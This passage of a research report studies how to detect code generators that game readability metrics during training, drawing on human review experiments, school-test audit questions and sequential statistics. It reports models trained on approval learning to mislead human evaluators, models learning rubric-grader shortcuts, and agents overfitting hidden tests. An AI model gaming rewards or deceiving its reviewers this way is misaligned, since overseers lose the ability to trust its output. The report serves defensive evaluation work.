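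The solver also got 43% of the problems wrong, and a faithful translator has to keep those wrong answers. A clear rewrite of a wrong solution is useful if it exposes the mistake and harmful if it makes the mistake more believable. Only a test on people could show which happens more often.

For code, the obvious equivalent is to have one model write a working program and another rewrite it for readers. But it is much harder to check that two programs behave the same than that two numbers match, and Borg, Tornhill and colleagues found that models sometimes break code when they restructure it.

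Nobody appears to have repeated the OpenAI experiment on code. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) comes closest, with a game in which GPT-4o helps the weaker GPT-4o-mini decide whether a Python program meets its specification. The best versions of the game raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The game trained models to discuss existing code, not to write clearer code, and the judge was always a model. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes another automatic test, which gives a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how well the weaker model can continue it.

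### Why the check needs faulty code

If a team shows people only correct code, it can measure completeness (how often they accept correct code) but not soundness (how often they reject faulty code).

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming experiment that shows how much such a check can miss. The researchers trained a coding model on an automatic stand-in for human approval. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which was which. The students had up to ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

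| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted as correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were correct barely more often. Nine of the ten students made more errors when judging the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on each one. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the model on actual correctness, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

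After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, so this was not readability gaming, and a readability metric might have flagged them. A generator trained on such a metric would probably produce wrong programs that look neat, and nobody seems to have tested how well people find errors in such programs.

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why people might accept more code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models that oversee other models' work, but it works for people too. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting something. If z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve,

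d′ = z(share of sound code accepted) − z(share of faulty code accepted)

Here is an invented example with three versions of the same set of functions.

| | Sound code accepted | Faulty code accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Polished | 85% | 50% | 1.04 |
| Clearer | 85% | 15% | 2.07 |

The polished and clearer versions look equally good when the test uses only sound code, but adding faulty code shows that polish only made reviewers more willing to accept whatever they saw. *Beyond Accuracy* proposes an opposite bias, in which longer explanations make overseers reject more work, including correct work, without necessarily making them worse at telling correct work from incorrect work. If a test used only faulty code, the extra rejections would look like an improvement.

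### Where the faulty samples come from

One source of faulty code is the generator's own solutions that fail hidden tests. These are realistic, but generators fail more often on hard tasks, so the faulty samples may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to presentation. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by using only problems that had both right and wrong solutions. This excluded about a third of the problems in each round, because all 128 attempts were right or all were wrong. A strong generator may leave very few usable tasks.

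The alternative is to plant faults in working code. *Neural Interactive Proofs* used a model to insert a subtle bug into one of two solutions to each problem, then confirmed that the altered solution failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters. Sound and faulty code look alike when the edits are that small, so reviewers can't tell them apart by style, which the verifier may have done in the mathematics game.

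To detect readability gaming, a team can plant the same fault in the code from before and after the optimization. Suppose the parcel function should charge 12 for parcels over 10 kilograms. Changing `weight > 10` to `weight >= 10` in both versions overcharges for a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms. Each reviewer gets the specification and one version of the code, either with the fault or without it. If reviewers of the optimized version miss the fault more often, and are no better at recognizing the sound code, the optimization has made the code harder to check.

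Reviewers should also point to the line they think is wrong, because when half the samples are faulty, a reviewer who guesses gets the verdict right half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most research of this kind measures only whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether they find the actual error. Their five datasets, one of them on coding, pair correct solutions with flawed ones in which experts have marked the errors. A team that plants faults already knows where they are.

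Reviewers who expect faults in half of the samples will probably read more carefully than they do at work. The test therefore can't measure how many bugs a team's reviewers normally miss, but it can still show which version makes a bug easier to find.

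## Audit questions in school tests

Schools faced this problem long before anyone trained a code generator. When a state judges its schools by a test, teachers have a reason to concentrate on whatever raises the score, and scores can rise by more than students' knowledge does. Education researchers call this score inflation. They check for it by comparing the rewarded test with an audit test, a second test that carries little or no reward and so serves as a reference. They have done this for decades, far longer than anyone has checked code metrics this way.

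### State tests against a national test

The usual audit test in the United States is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). It typically tests about 1,750 students per state in each subject and grade, and it reports results only for states and some large cities, so a teacher has little to gain from preparing a class for it. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) compared NAEP trends with trends on the states' own tests and found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

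On average, the gap grows slowly. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) puts Jacob's figures for four states in the 1990s at 0.08 standard deviations every two years, about enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd, and gives its own estimate of 0.05 for 2009 to 2024. Single cases can be far larger. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes a state where fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP.

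A gap between results on two tests can't be explained from the scores alone, because the tests may cover different things. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, for example, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found that Texas fourth graders had improved more on NAEP mathematics than students nationally, so some of their progress was real. But they had improved even more on the state test, and Texas eighth graders had not improved more than students nationally on NAEP.

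Jacob went through the Texas results question by question. Several likely explanations, including NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers, didn't account for the gap. Differences in skills and format explained it for fourth graders, but not for eighth graders.

The fourth-grade explanation doesn't rule out score inflation on the Texas test. If teachers drill the skills and formats on their own state's test, students will improve mainly on those, and the gap will look like a difference in content. The same ambiguity arises when a readability metric and a reference score diverge. A team that stores results for each criterion separately can at least see where the divergence comes from, as Jacob did.

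### Whether students try

Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, objects to auditing test scores this way. Students often don't try on a test that doesn't count, so Phelps considers low-stakes scores too unreliable for an audit. Phelps also disputes that high stakes cause score inflation. In the 1980s, the physician John Cannell found that every state using commercial tests with national norms reported above-average scores. Those tests had no stakes, but schools often ran them without supervision and could reuse the same questions every year. Phelps says that university admission tests and licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security, show no inflation.

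Low effort on an audit test is a smaller problem for trends than for single scores. If students try equally little every year, their scores are too low but the trend is unaffected. Effort that varies from year to year adds noise, but it would have to keep falling to hide a real gain.

Phelps's point about security is stronger, and it applies to hidden code measures too, because people can learn a reused measure even if nobody rewards them for it. But the secure exams also change their questions often, so the comparison can't separate the effect of guarding the questions from the effect of making them hard to predict.

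### Audit questions inside the rewarded test

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, share the worry about effort. They also note that NAEP covers only three grades, doesn't run every year and uses a different scale from the state tests. They propose self-monitoring assessments, which mix audit questions into the rewarded test. Students answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so they should try about equally hard on both, though they may still put less effort into an audit question that looks unusually difficult.

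An audit question tests knowledge that matters but avoids patterns teachers can predict. For example, questions on the Pythagorean theorem in the Massachusetts tenth-grade test generally had whole-number answers, so a test-preparation book told students to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. Students could then find the missing side without knowing the theorem. An audit question could use a triangle whose third side isn't a whole number and let students use a calculator. Other audit questions can cover parts of the curriculum that the test always leaves out.

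Audit questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to coaching, so researchers need to know how uncoached students would do on both audit and regular questions. The cleanest way to find out is to include both in the first year of the test. But nobody knows then which patterns will recur or which ones teachers will exploit. If the designers wait a few years, they can write better audit questions, but they no longer have uncoached students to compare with.

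Koretz and Béguin suggest several ways around this. The designers can try out several sets of audit questions in the first year and then rotate them, using a different set each year. They can also give both kinds of question to students in another state, where schools don't face the test. Failing that, they can compare groups, because the gap between routine and audit questions should be larger where teachers coach more. An earlier study in Kentucky made a similar comparison between new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, schools with larger score gains did modestly worse on the new questions relative to the reused ones, but reading showed no such pattern.

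Making the entire test unpredictable would remove the need for an audit. Koretz and Béguin think this is impractical, because it would take a huge number of new questions and make scores hard to compare between years.

### Three pilots in New York

Koretz and colleagues ran three studies of audit questions in grades 4, 7 and 8 in New York. The state's mathematics scores were already known to be inflated, so the studies could test whether audit questions would detect the inflation. Over the first three years of the state's eighth-grade test, scores rose nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period.

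| Study | Where students met the audit questions | Audit questions per student | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A separate tryout of new questions | 6 | Small samples, and students may not have tried |
| B | The real test | At most 4 | Very few audit questions |
| C | The real test, after the state added topics it had never tested | More than in A or B | The researchers didn't choose the questions |

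None of the studies had results from before the coaching began, so the researchers compared groups of students. The most important group was "bubble students", who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before. Schools gain most when these students reach that mark, so teachers have the strongest reason to coach them.

The researchers reported grade 4 results for seven of eight versions of the test. In all seven, the gap between routine and audit questions was significantly larger for bubble students than for others, and in six the p-value was below 0.001. In Study C, the gap was also larger for poor students and in schools with more of them. The effect of a student's own poverty was about a third of the effect of being a bubble student.

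Other results were disappointing. In most grade 7 versions, the audit questions were hardly more difficult than the routine ones, so they were probably too familiar to work as an audit. Study C also produced nothing useful in one of the two higher grades. Koretz and colleagues suspect that the state had already made the routine questions there less predictable, leaving little for the audit questions to detect.

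Even the consistent grade 4 result could have arisen without coaching, because the audit questions in that grade were harder than the routine ones. A difference in difficulty mainly affects the gap for students in the middle of the range, since the strongest students answer both kinds correctly and the weakest miss both. Students just below the proficient mark could therefore have a larger gap. The researchers' method assumes that only inflation makes the gap differ between groups.

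### Why the difference between two scores is so noisy

The pilots' biggest problem was that a student's score on the routine questions minus their score on the audit questions had very low reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than chance, from 0 (all chance) to 1 (no chance). In some versions, the reliability of this difference was effectively zero. Koretz and colleagues reported only the versions where it was at least 0.05. In grade 4, five of the eight versions reached 0.10.

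If both scores have the same spread, the formula is

reliability of the difference = [(r₁ + r₂)/2 − c] ÷ (1 − c)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and c is the correlation between them. Suppose the routine score has a reliability of 0.90, the short audit score has 0.50, and the two correlate at 0.60. The difference then has a reliability of

(0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

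Subtracting one score from the other removes most of what they share, the student's general ability in mathematics. The chance errors are independent, so they don't cancel and their variances add up. With the variance of each score set to 1, the errors contribute 0.10 and 0.50. The difference has a variance of 0.80, which leaves only 0.20 for real differences between students. If the correlation were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the reliability would drop from 0.25 to 0.14.

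Adding audit questions improves the reliability of the audit score more than that of the difference between the routine and audit scores. By the standard formula for test length, tripling the number of audit questions would raise the audit score's reliability from 0.50 to 0.75. But this would also raise its correlation with the routine score to about 0.73, so the reliability of the difference would rise only from 0.25 to 0.34.

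Separate audit tests have the same problem, because each trend is already a difference between two years. reardon and colleagues estimate that two-year trends have a reliability of 0.45 on NAEP and 0.49 to 0.61 on state tests, and that the true correlation between the two trends is 0.74 to 0.83. If both trends vary about equally between states, the formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.13 to 0.23 for the gap between them. Two years of data can therefore show that state tests overstate progress on average, but are little help in identifying which states have the most inflation.

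Low reliability makes an audit less informative about individual students, but it can still measure the average gap between routine and audit scores precisely. If coaching raised every student's routine score by the same amount, the average gap would be easy to measure in a large sample. The reliability of the gap could still be zero, because its true size would be the same for every student. The New York researchers couldn't use the average gap because they didn't know how large it would have been without coaching.

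### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions about code

For code, a team can ask reviewers two kinds of question about the same sample in one session. Routine questions cover what the visible metric rewards, and audit questions cover the metric's purpose in a way the generator hasn't trained on. These example questions are invented, and the answers are for the two versions of the parcel function from the start of this report.

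| Question | Kind | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every function contain a comment? | Routine | no | yes |
| Does any comment tell you something the code doesn't? | Audit | no | no |
| Is every function shorter than 20 lines? | Routine | yes | yes |
| Can you tell what each function does without opening another? | Audit | yes | no |
| Does every function name consist of whole words? | Routine | yes | yes |
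| Does every function name say what the function returns? | Audit | yes | no |

The first version passes two questions of each kind, while the second passes all three routine questions and none of the audit questions. The same reviewer answers both kinds, so strictness or fatigue affects both scores. Asking the questions in random order keeps the audit questions from always coming last, when the reviewer is least attentive.

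The code team also has an advantage over New York because it can still get a baseline from the original model, even for new audit questions. It can therefore rely on the change in the average gap, which is much easier to measure than the gap for each function. Trying to identify individual gamed functions from a few yes-or-no answers would run into the same noise as the pilots did. Adding functions makes the average more precise, but it won't correct for badly chosen audit questions, because the same few questions apply to every function.

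If the audit questions closely resemble the routine ones, as in grade 7, the generator's tricks may work on both. If they are very different, a gap in scores may only mean that they measure another quality, as may be the case in Texas, where the tests differed in content. Matched pairs like those in the table are a reasonable compromise, and a trial on deliberately gamed code would show whether they work.

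The worry about motivation mostly doesn't apply to generated code. Students have to answer the audit questions themselves, but a generator has finished its code before a reviewer asks anything, so only the reviewers' effort matters.

The yearly schedule doesn't suit model training either. Teachers see a new test once a year and need time to notice its patterns, while a model can learn a fixed grader's weaknesses in less than a day of training. Audit questions could therefore stop being a reliable check within a single run if the answers affect the reward. But a team can audit any saved checkpoint without waiting a year for the next result.

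Koretz and Béguin also describe a political obstacle to audits. Everyone in a school system benefits from rising scores, and in the short run an audit can only leave the reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They conclude that adopting one will take a change in policy or an independent party with no stake in the scores. A team whose bonus depends on a readability metric has the same reason not to write good audit questions, so someone else should write them.

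## How many checks are needed, how often, and at what cost

A check with too few people or too little code will usually miss gaming, and one that is large enough can take hundreds of hours. The calculations below mostly use the standard significance level of 5%, meaning that a check of two equally clear versions wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, and the standard power of 80%, meaning that a check detects a real difference of the planned size 80% of the time. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, point out that these settings imply that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss. A team that would lose more by shipping gamed code than by investigating a false alarm should aim for higher power.

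### Sample sizes for the main comparisons

If reviewers in a paired review prefer one version in a share p of pairs, the team needs

pairs = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. The last column assumes ten minutes per pair.

| Reviewers prefer one version in | Pairs needed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of pairs | 47 | 8 |
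| 60% of pairs | 194 | 32 |
| 55% of pairs | 783 | 131 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the work. The 159 pairs in Robeyns and Aitchison's review could detect a preference of about 61%.

These numbers count only pairs in which the reviewer makes a choice. Assuming reviewers see no difference in 60% of pairs, the team needs 485 pairs to get 194 choices.

For reading times, each reader contributes a time on old code and a time on new code. With d as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences,

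paired readings = (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 87 paired readings, or about 90 after correcting for having to estimate the standard deviation. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two in reading time, the check could detect new code that takes about 23% longer to read.

For correct answers from two separate groups, the formula in Naqvi and colleagues' guide is

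readings per group = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% correct takes about 290 readings per group. Measuring accuracy therefore takes many readings unless each one comes with several questions.

Before starting, the team has to choose how large a difference it wants to detect. Naqvi and colleagues recommend the smallest difference that would matter, and warn that published effects tend to be exaggerated. Reviewers in Robeyns and Aitchison's experiment preferred one version 78.6% of the time. A team that expected the same rate would plan only 22 pairs, which would give it about a 15% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%.

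Very small hidden test sets are common. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that cannot see part of their test suite. Most of these hidden sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 percentage points. The largest had 19 cases, and its pass rate rose by 10.5 points, which is only two cases, while the pass rate on the visible tests rose by 11.1 points. The paper treats this result as its one solid piece of evidence that the improvement was general.

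### Showing that nothing improved

To confirm readability gaming, the team has to rule out an improvement in comprehensibility large enough to matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't do this, because a small check rarely finds anything significant.

If reviewers really have no preference, a team needs about 150 pairs to rule out that they prefer the new version in 60% of pairs or more, with a 5% chance of ruling this out wrongly. Ruling out 55% or more takes about 615 pairs. A team with only 150 pairs can therefore say that any gain in clarity is modest, but not that there is none.

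The method in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) classifies an update to a language model as better, worse, or unchanged within a tolerance that the developer sets in advance. "Unchanged" is the important verdict for detecting gaming, and a test that looks only for a difference can't establish that.

### Judgments that are not independent

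The formulas assume that every judgment is independent, but one reviewer's judgments all share that reviewer's tastes. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. If each reviewer judges 20 pairs and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the number of pairs needed from 194 to 379. The 0.05 is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published this correlation for readability reviews.

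Adding pairs doesn't help much when there are few reviewers. The judgments of k reviewers are equivalent to at most k/ρ independent ones, however many pairs they judge. With ρ = 0.05, five reviewers provide the equivalent of at most 100 independent judgments, which is too few to reliably detect a 60% preference.

Judgments about the same task are also correlated, sometimes strongly. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment in which models edited code in 36 tasks, each repeated 13 times. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 13 repetitions together provided hardly more information than one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller found a similar problem in a reading test for language models, where many questions are about the same passage. Accounting for this tripled the margin of error.

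Adding tasks is usually more useful than collecting more opinions on each task. In Miller's example, answers are scored yes or no, and questions range evenly from nearly impossible to nearly certain. A second answer to every question lowers the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. If paired reviews behave similarly, a team should review most pairs once and get second reviews of only enough pairs to measure how well reviewers agree.

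### Finding rare gaming

An average can hide a few badly gamed functions. To find at least one case of a problem that affects a share π of functions, with probability γ, a team has to read

functions = ln(1 − γ) ÷ ln(1 − π)

The formula comes from Viechtbauer and colleagues' work on pilot studies. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* used it to plan a survey pilot. If 5% of functions are gamed, reviewers need to read 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If we assume they recognize only half of the gamed functions they read, the effective rate falls to 2.5% and they need to read 119. If only 1% of functions are gamed, they need to read 299, even if they recognize every gamed function.

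By the same calculation, if perfect reviewers read 59 randomly chosen functions and find no gamed ones, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all functions are gamed. A codebase with 10,000 functions could still contain hundreds of them.

### When gaming starts

How often to check depends on how quickly gaming spreads once it begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some of the few measurements. In its experiments, biased graders rewarded a small model for one shortcut at a time, such as praising itself or using certain words. The model learned the shortcut in six of eight setups, starting between training steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within the next 100 steps.

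Models learned a shortcut sooner if it often appeared in good answers early in training than if it mostly appeared in bad ones. If this holds for code, a model would exploit features like comments and short functions early, because good code has them too.

Small, frequent checks can catch a sudden exploit. Suppose reviewers know to look for comments that repeat the code, and the share of functions with such comments rises from 5% to 45% (both figures are assumed). By the formula for two groups, 15 functions from each checkpoint are enough to detect the rise. Detecting a slow loss of clarity takes a large comparison.

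A team can't calculate a safe number of steps from how well its metric agrees with people. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study selecting only the items that score highest on an imperfect metric. If very large errors are fairly common, even a metric with a correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive when less than the top 49% of items are kept. If the errors follow a normal curve, the metric loses its value much more slowly. A team can't tell from ordinary code which case applies, because the extreme errors appear mainly in code with extreme scores.

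### A plan for a run of 600 steps

Here is a full example. The run has 600 steps and clarity peaks near step 240, as in the medical run by Yang and colleagues. All the other figures for the run are assumptions:

- Reviewers prefer the code from step 240 to the original model's code in 70% of pairs.
- By step 600, they no longer prefer it to the original.
- Clarity rises evenly up to the peak and falls evenly after it.
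- Each pair takes ten minutes.
- Each check is large enough to detect a 60% preference.

| Plan | Pairs | Reviewer hours | Hours with a design effect of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at step 600 | 194 | 32 | 63 |
| A check every 40 steps | 2,910 | 485 | 946 |

The single check shows no clear preference for the trained model over the original, although the metric has kept rising. The team learns that the run has probably failed, but not that the model was much better at step 240. The 360 training steps after that made the code worse.

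The frequent checks detect the improvement by step 240 but not the decline at step 280. By then, clarity has fallen so little that reviewers comparing the two checkpoints would still choose the newer one in about 48% of pairs, and detecting this would take roughly 3,500 pairs. With 194 pairs per check, the team has a good chance of noticing the decline only after step 400, provided it compares each checkpoint directly with the best earlier one. Comparing both with the original model instead would combine the errors of two measurements.

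For a small run, wasting the computing time may be cheaper than checking more often. At the speed of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the 360 wasted steps take about 27 hours on 16 graphics processors. Those roughly 430 processor-hours probably cost much less than the 453 extra reviewer hours. Forty steps would also take only about three hours, so 11 people would have to review continuously to finish each check before the next.

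If the team saves its checkpoints, it can search them afterwards. Comparing steps 120, 240, 360 and 480 with the original takes another 776 pairs, or 129 hours, and would probably lead the team to step 240 or 360. With the final check, the total is 162 hours, a third of the time needed to check every 40 steps. A run on thousands of processors would change this calculation, because stopping it 200 steps early could save enough money to pay for a lot of reviewing.

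### Repeated looks and false alarms

The plan with 15 checks has another problem. If the two versions are equally clear throughout and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 15 independent checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54%

Some of these would be false reports of improvement. The chance of at least one false report that the code got worse is 32%.

Repeatedly testing one comparison as judgments are added causes the same problem, though more slowly, because successive results share most of their data. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a medical trial with 20 looks at the accumulating results. Ordinary tests gave false alarms in 13% to 15% of trials, against a target of 2.5%.

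The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of checks. With 15 checks, each has a threshold of 0.33%, and detecting a 60% preference takes 354 pairs instead of 194. The whole plan grows from 485 to 885 hours.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of paired reviews needed by letting the team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In one version, the team starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of its current total on each pair that the reviewer will choose the older version. It gains the amount it bet if it is right and loses that amount if it is wrong. If reviewers have no preference, the bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40, however often the team checks. A separate bet on the newer version has the same limit, so if the team stops when either bet reaches 40 units, the total chance of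 a false alarm is at most 5%.

If reviewers prefer the older version in 70% of pairs, the bet on it reaches 40 units after about 60 pairs on average. At 60%, it takes about 190. If reviewers have no preference, both bets usually shrink, so the team needs to set a maximum number of pairs. For 15 checks, the team can start new bets at each check and require 600 units instead of 40, which raises the averages to about 110 pairs at 70% and 320 at 60%. Carrying the money over from one check to the next would work badly here, because the bet on the older version would lose nearly everything while the code was improving.

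A betting test lets a team stop at any time, but it can be less likely to detect a real effect. In the simulation by Sokolova and Sokolov, a betting test detected the real effect in 72.3% of trials, while a method designed for the 20 planned looks detected it in 86.1%. With continuous monitoring, the betting test did better. The planned method therefore suits a team that analyzes reviews in planned batches, and betting suits one that watches a live dashboard.

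Stopping early saves the most testing when differences are large. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applied a sequential method to the test results of 395 language models. For twenty models spread across the ranking, half of the questions on one benchmark were enough to confirm 91% of the true differences. For twenty models near the top, the early data supported much less of the ranking.

### How a hidden check wears out

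Even with correct error rates, a hidden check loses value when the team acts on its results. Suppose 15 checkpoints are all exactly as clear as the original, and the team reviews 194 pairs for each and keeps the checkpoint that reviewers prefer most often. On average, reviewers will prefer that checkpoint in about 56% of its pairs by chance alone, compared with 50% in a new sample.

The problem gets worse when the team also uses the results to decide what to try next, because later versions are then partly fitted to the hidden sample. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Kaggle's data-science competitions, where competitors repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a hidden test set. When the organizers finally score the models on a second, unused set, the results often show that competitors had fitted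 their models to the first. Using a fresh sample for every question avoids this, but the data needed grows in proportion to the number of questions.

Thresholdout, which the same researchers introduced in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), makes one hidden set last longer. The team can study a training set freely but can reach the hidden set only through a program. For each question, such as the share of readers who answer correctly, the program does the following:

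1. It calculates the answer on both sets.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, it returns the answer from the training set.
3. Otherwise it returns the answer from the hidden set with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the team can't work out its exact value. This example assumes a threshold of 5 points and a starting budget of 3.

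| Version | Training set | Hidden set | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 70% | 72% | 3 |
| B | 78% | 69% | 70% | 2 |
| C | 75% | 73% | 75% | 2 |

For A and C, the team learns only that the two sets roughly agree, while for B it learns that much of the apparent gain was specific to the training set. The team can ask a huge number of questions of the hidden set as long as few of them use up the budget.

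The guarantee requires far too much data for a human check. For 15 questions, a budget of 3, answers accurate to within 10 points and a 5% chance of any error, the theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires about 3.3 million hidden readings. By a standard bound, 15 separate samples of 320 readings, or 4,800 in total, would give the same accuracy. The theorem has to cover someone deliberately trying to fit the hidden set, so Thresholdout may work with much less data in practice. But *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) also found that such worst-case guarantees often fail to beat splitting the sample.

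Several of Thresholdout's assumptions also fail when people judge code:

- *Stored data can answer new questions.* A program can score a new classifier on old data for free. Each new version of a function needs new readings from new readers.
- *The data are independent draws from one fixed source.* Functions from one project resemble each other, reviewers have tastes, and the kind of code a team writes changes over time.
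- *Nobody learns about the hidden set except through the program.* A reviewer who tells a colleague that the new comments are useless reveals more than the noise can hide.
- *Every result lies between 0 and 1.* This works for choices and correct answers, but reading times need an upper limit.

Thresholdout saves hidden data, but a human check mainly uses people's time, so the need for new readings matters most. The generator's ordinary work supplies as many new functions as the team wants, so drawing a fresh sample for each check takes little extra work.

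Fresh samples don't help if the measure is flawed. If the team keeps choosing the checkpoint whose tidy code appeals to reviewers, new reviewers with the same taste will prefer it too, so the team still needs comprehension tasks.

### Telling the team less

A team can still keep a hidden test set useful for longer by limiting what it reports. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest types. Its method, REUSE, compares each modified version with the current one on the same hidden set, and the agent learns only whether the new version was accepted. REUSE also requires stronger evidence as the rounds and acceptances add up, because the agent could have learned something from every earlier decision.

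Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted with the other methods were not real improvements, compared with none with REUSE. But REUSE's final programs were no better than those from the best competing methods, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm in this setting.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found similarly mild effects with research agents on eight machine-learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. Serious overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents access to the hidden data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 such cases, agents scored more than 10% better on that data than on data they had never seen.

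These experiments scored programs automatically, so they can't show how quickly a human readability check becomes unreliable with repeated use. They do suggest that a team can manage with very little feedback. A group of reviewers could report only "clearer", "less clear" or "no important difference" during the run and give detailed comments afterwards.

### Cheap measures on everything, people on a sample

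The cheapest design has two stages. A program scores every function on several hidden measures and flags suspicious ones, such as those with a high visible score but poor hidden scores. People then check some of the flagged functions and a random sample of the rest.

The random sample is essential because the measures can't flag a kind of gaming that nobody anticipated. The two groups also need separate calculations. All the counts in this example are assumptions.

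| | Functions | Read by people | Gamed among those read | Estimated total gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 150 | 3 (2%) | 190 |

An estimated 390 of the codebase's 10,000 functions are gamed, or 3.9%. Pooling the readings would give 63 of 300, or 21%. Nearly half of the estimated 390 are functions the program didn't flag. That part of the estimate is very uncertain, because finding three gamed functions among the 150 unflagged ones read is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 40 to 540 gamed functions that weren't flagged.

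A language model judge can take part in the cheap stage. If it predicts that reviewers will prefer the new version in 62% of pairs, but a random human-reviewed sample shows that it overestimates by 7 points on average (both figures are assumed), the corrected estimate is 55%. If the judge's scores have a correlation of r with human judgments, then with the best possible weighting the team needs 1 − r² times as many human judgments as it would without the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol's average correlation of 0.54 with human readability ratings would save about 29%, and probably less for individual choices, which are noisier than average ratings. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of correction saves at most half of the human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

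Zhou and colleagues show that sending people only the cases on which the judge is unsure can backfire in sequential testing, because the test must allow for a confident judge being badly wrong. Their method therefore checks each case at least in proportion to how far the true result could fall below the prediction. It needed fewer labels than the other methods on two question-answering datasets. A common method that concentrates on uncertain cases needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their experiments did not involve code, but gamed code is designed or selected to look good, so a judge may well be confident about it.

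For the run of 600 steps, the team could compute the undisclosed measures every 40 steps and have people review 20 pairs each time, ten flagged and ten random. These numbers are also assumptions. If a shortcut had spread to 45% of functions and reviewers recognized it half the time, they would have a 92% chance of catching it in the ten random pairs alone. Gaming that spread more slowly or was rarer would show up as the random pairs accumulated over several checks.

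The team could add up to three large reviews: one when the small checks first suggest a problem, one at the end of the run, and one on the checkpoint it finally chooses. Dividing the 5% among three reviews raises the size of each from 194 to 259 pairs.

| Part of the plan | Pairs | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 small checks | 300 | 50 |
| Three large reviews | 777 | 130 |
| Total | 1,077 | 180 |

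This is about a fifth of the 885 hours needed for 15 large checks with the same protection against false alarms. Both figures roughly double if each reviewer judges 20 pairs with a correlation of 0.05. The review of the chosen checkpoint must use new functions and, if possible, new reviewers. If the team doesn't like the result and picks another checkpoint, that checkpoint also needs a fresh review.
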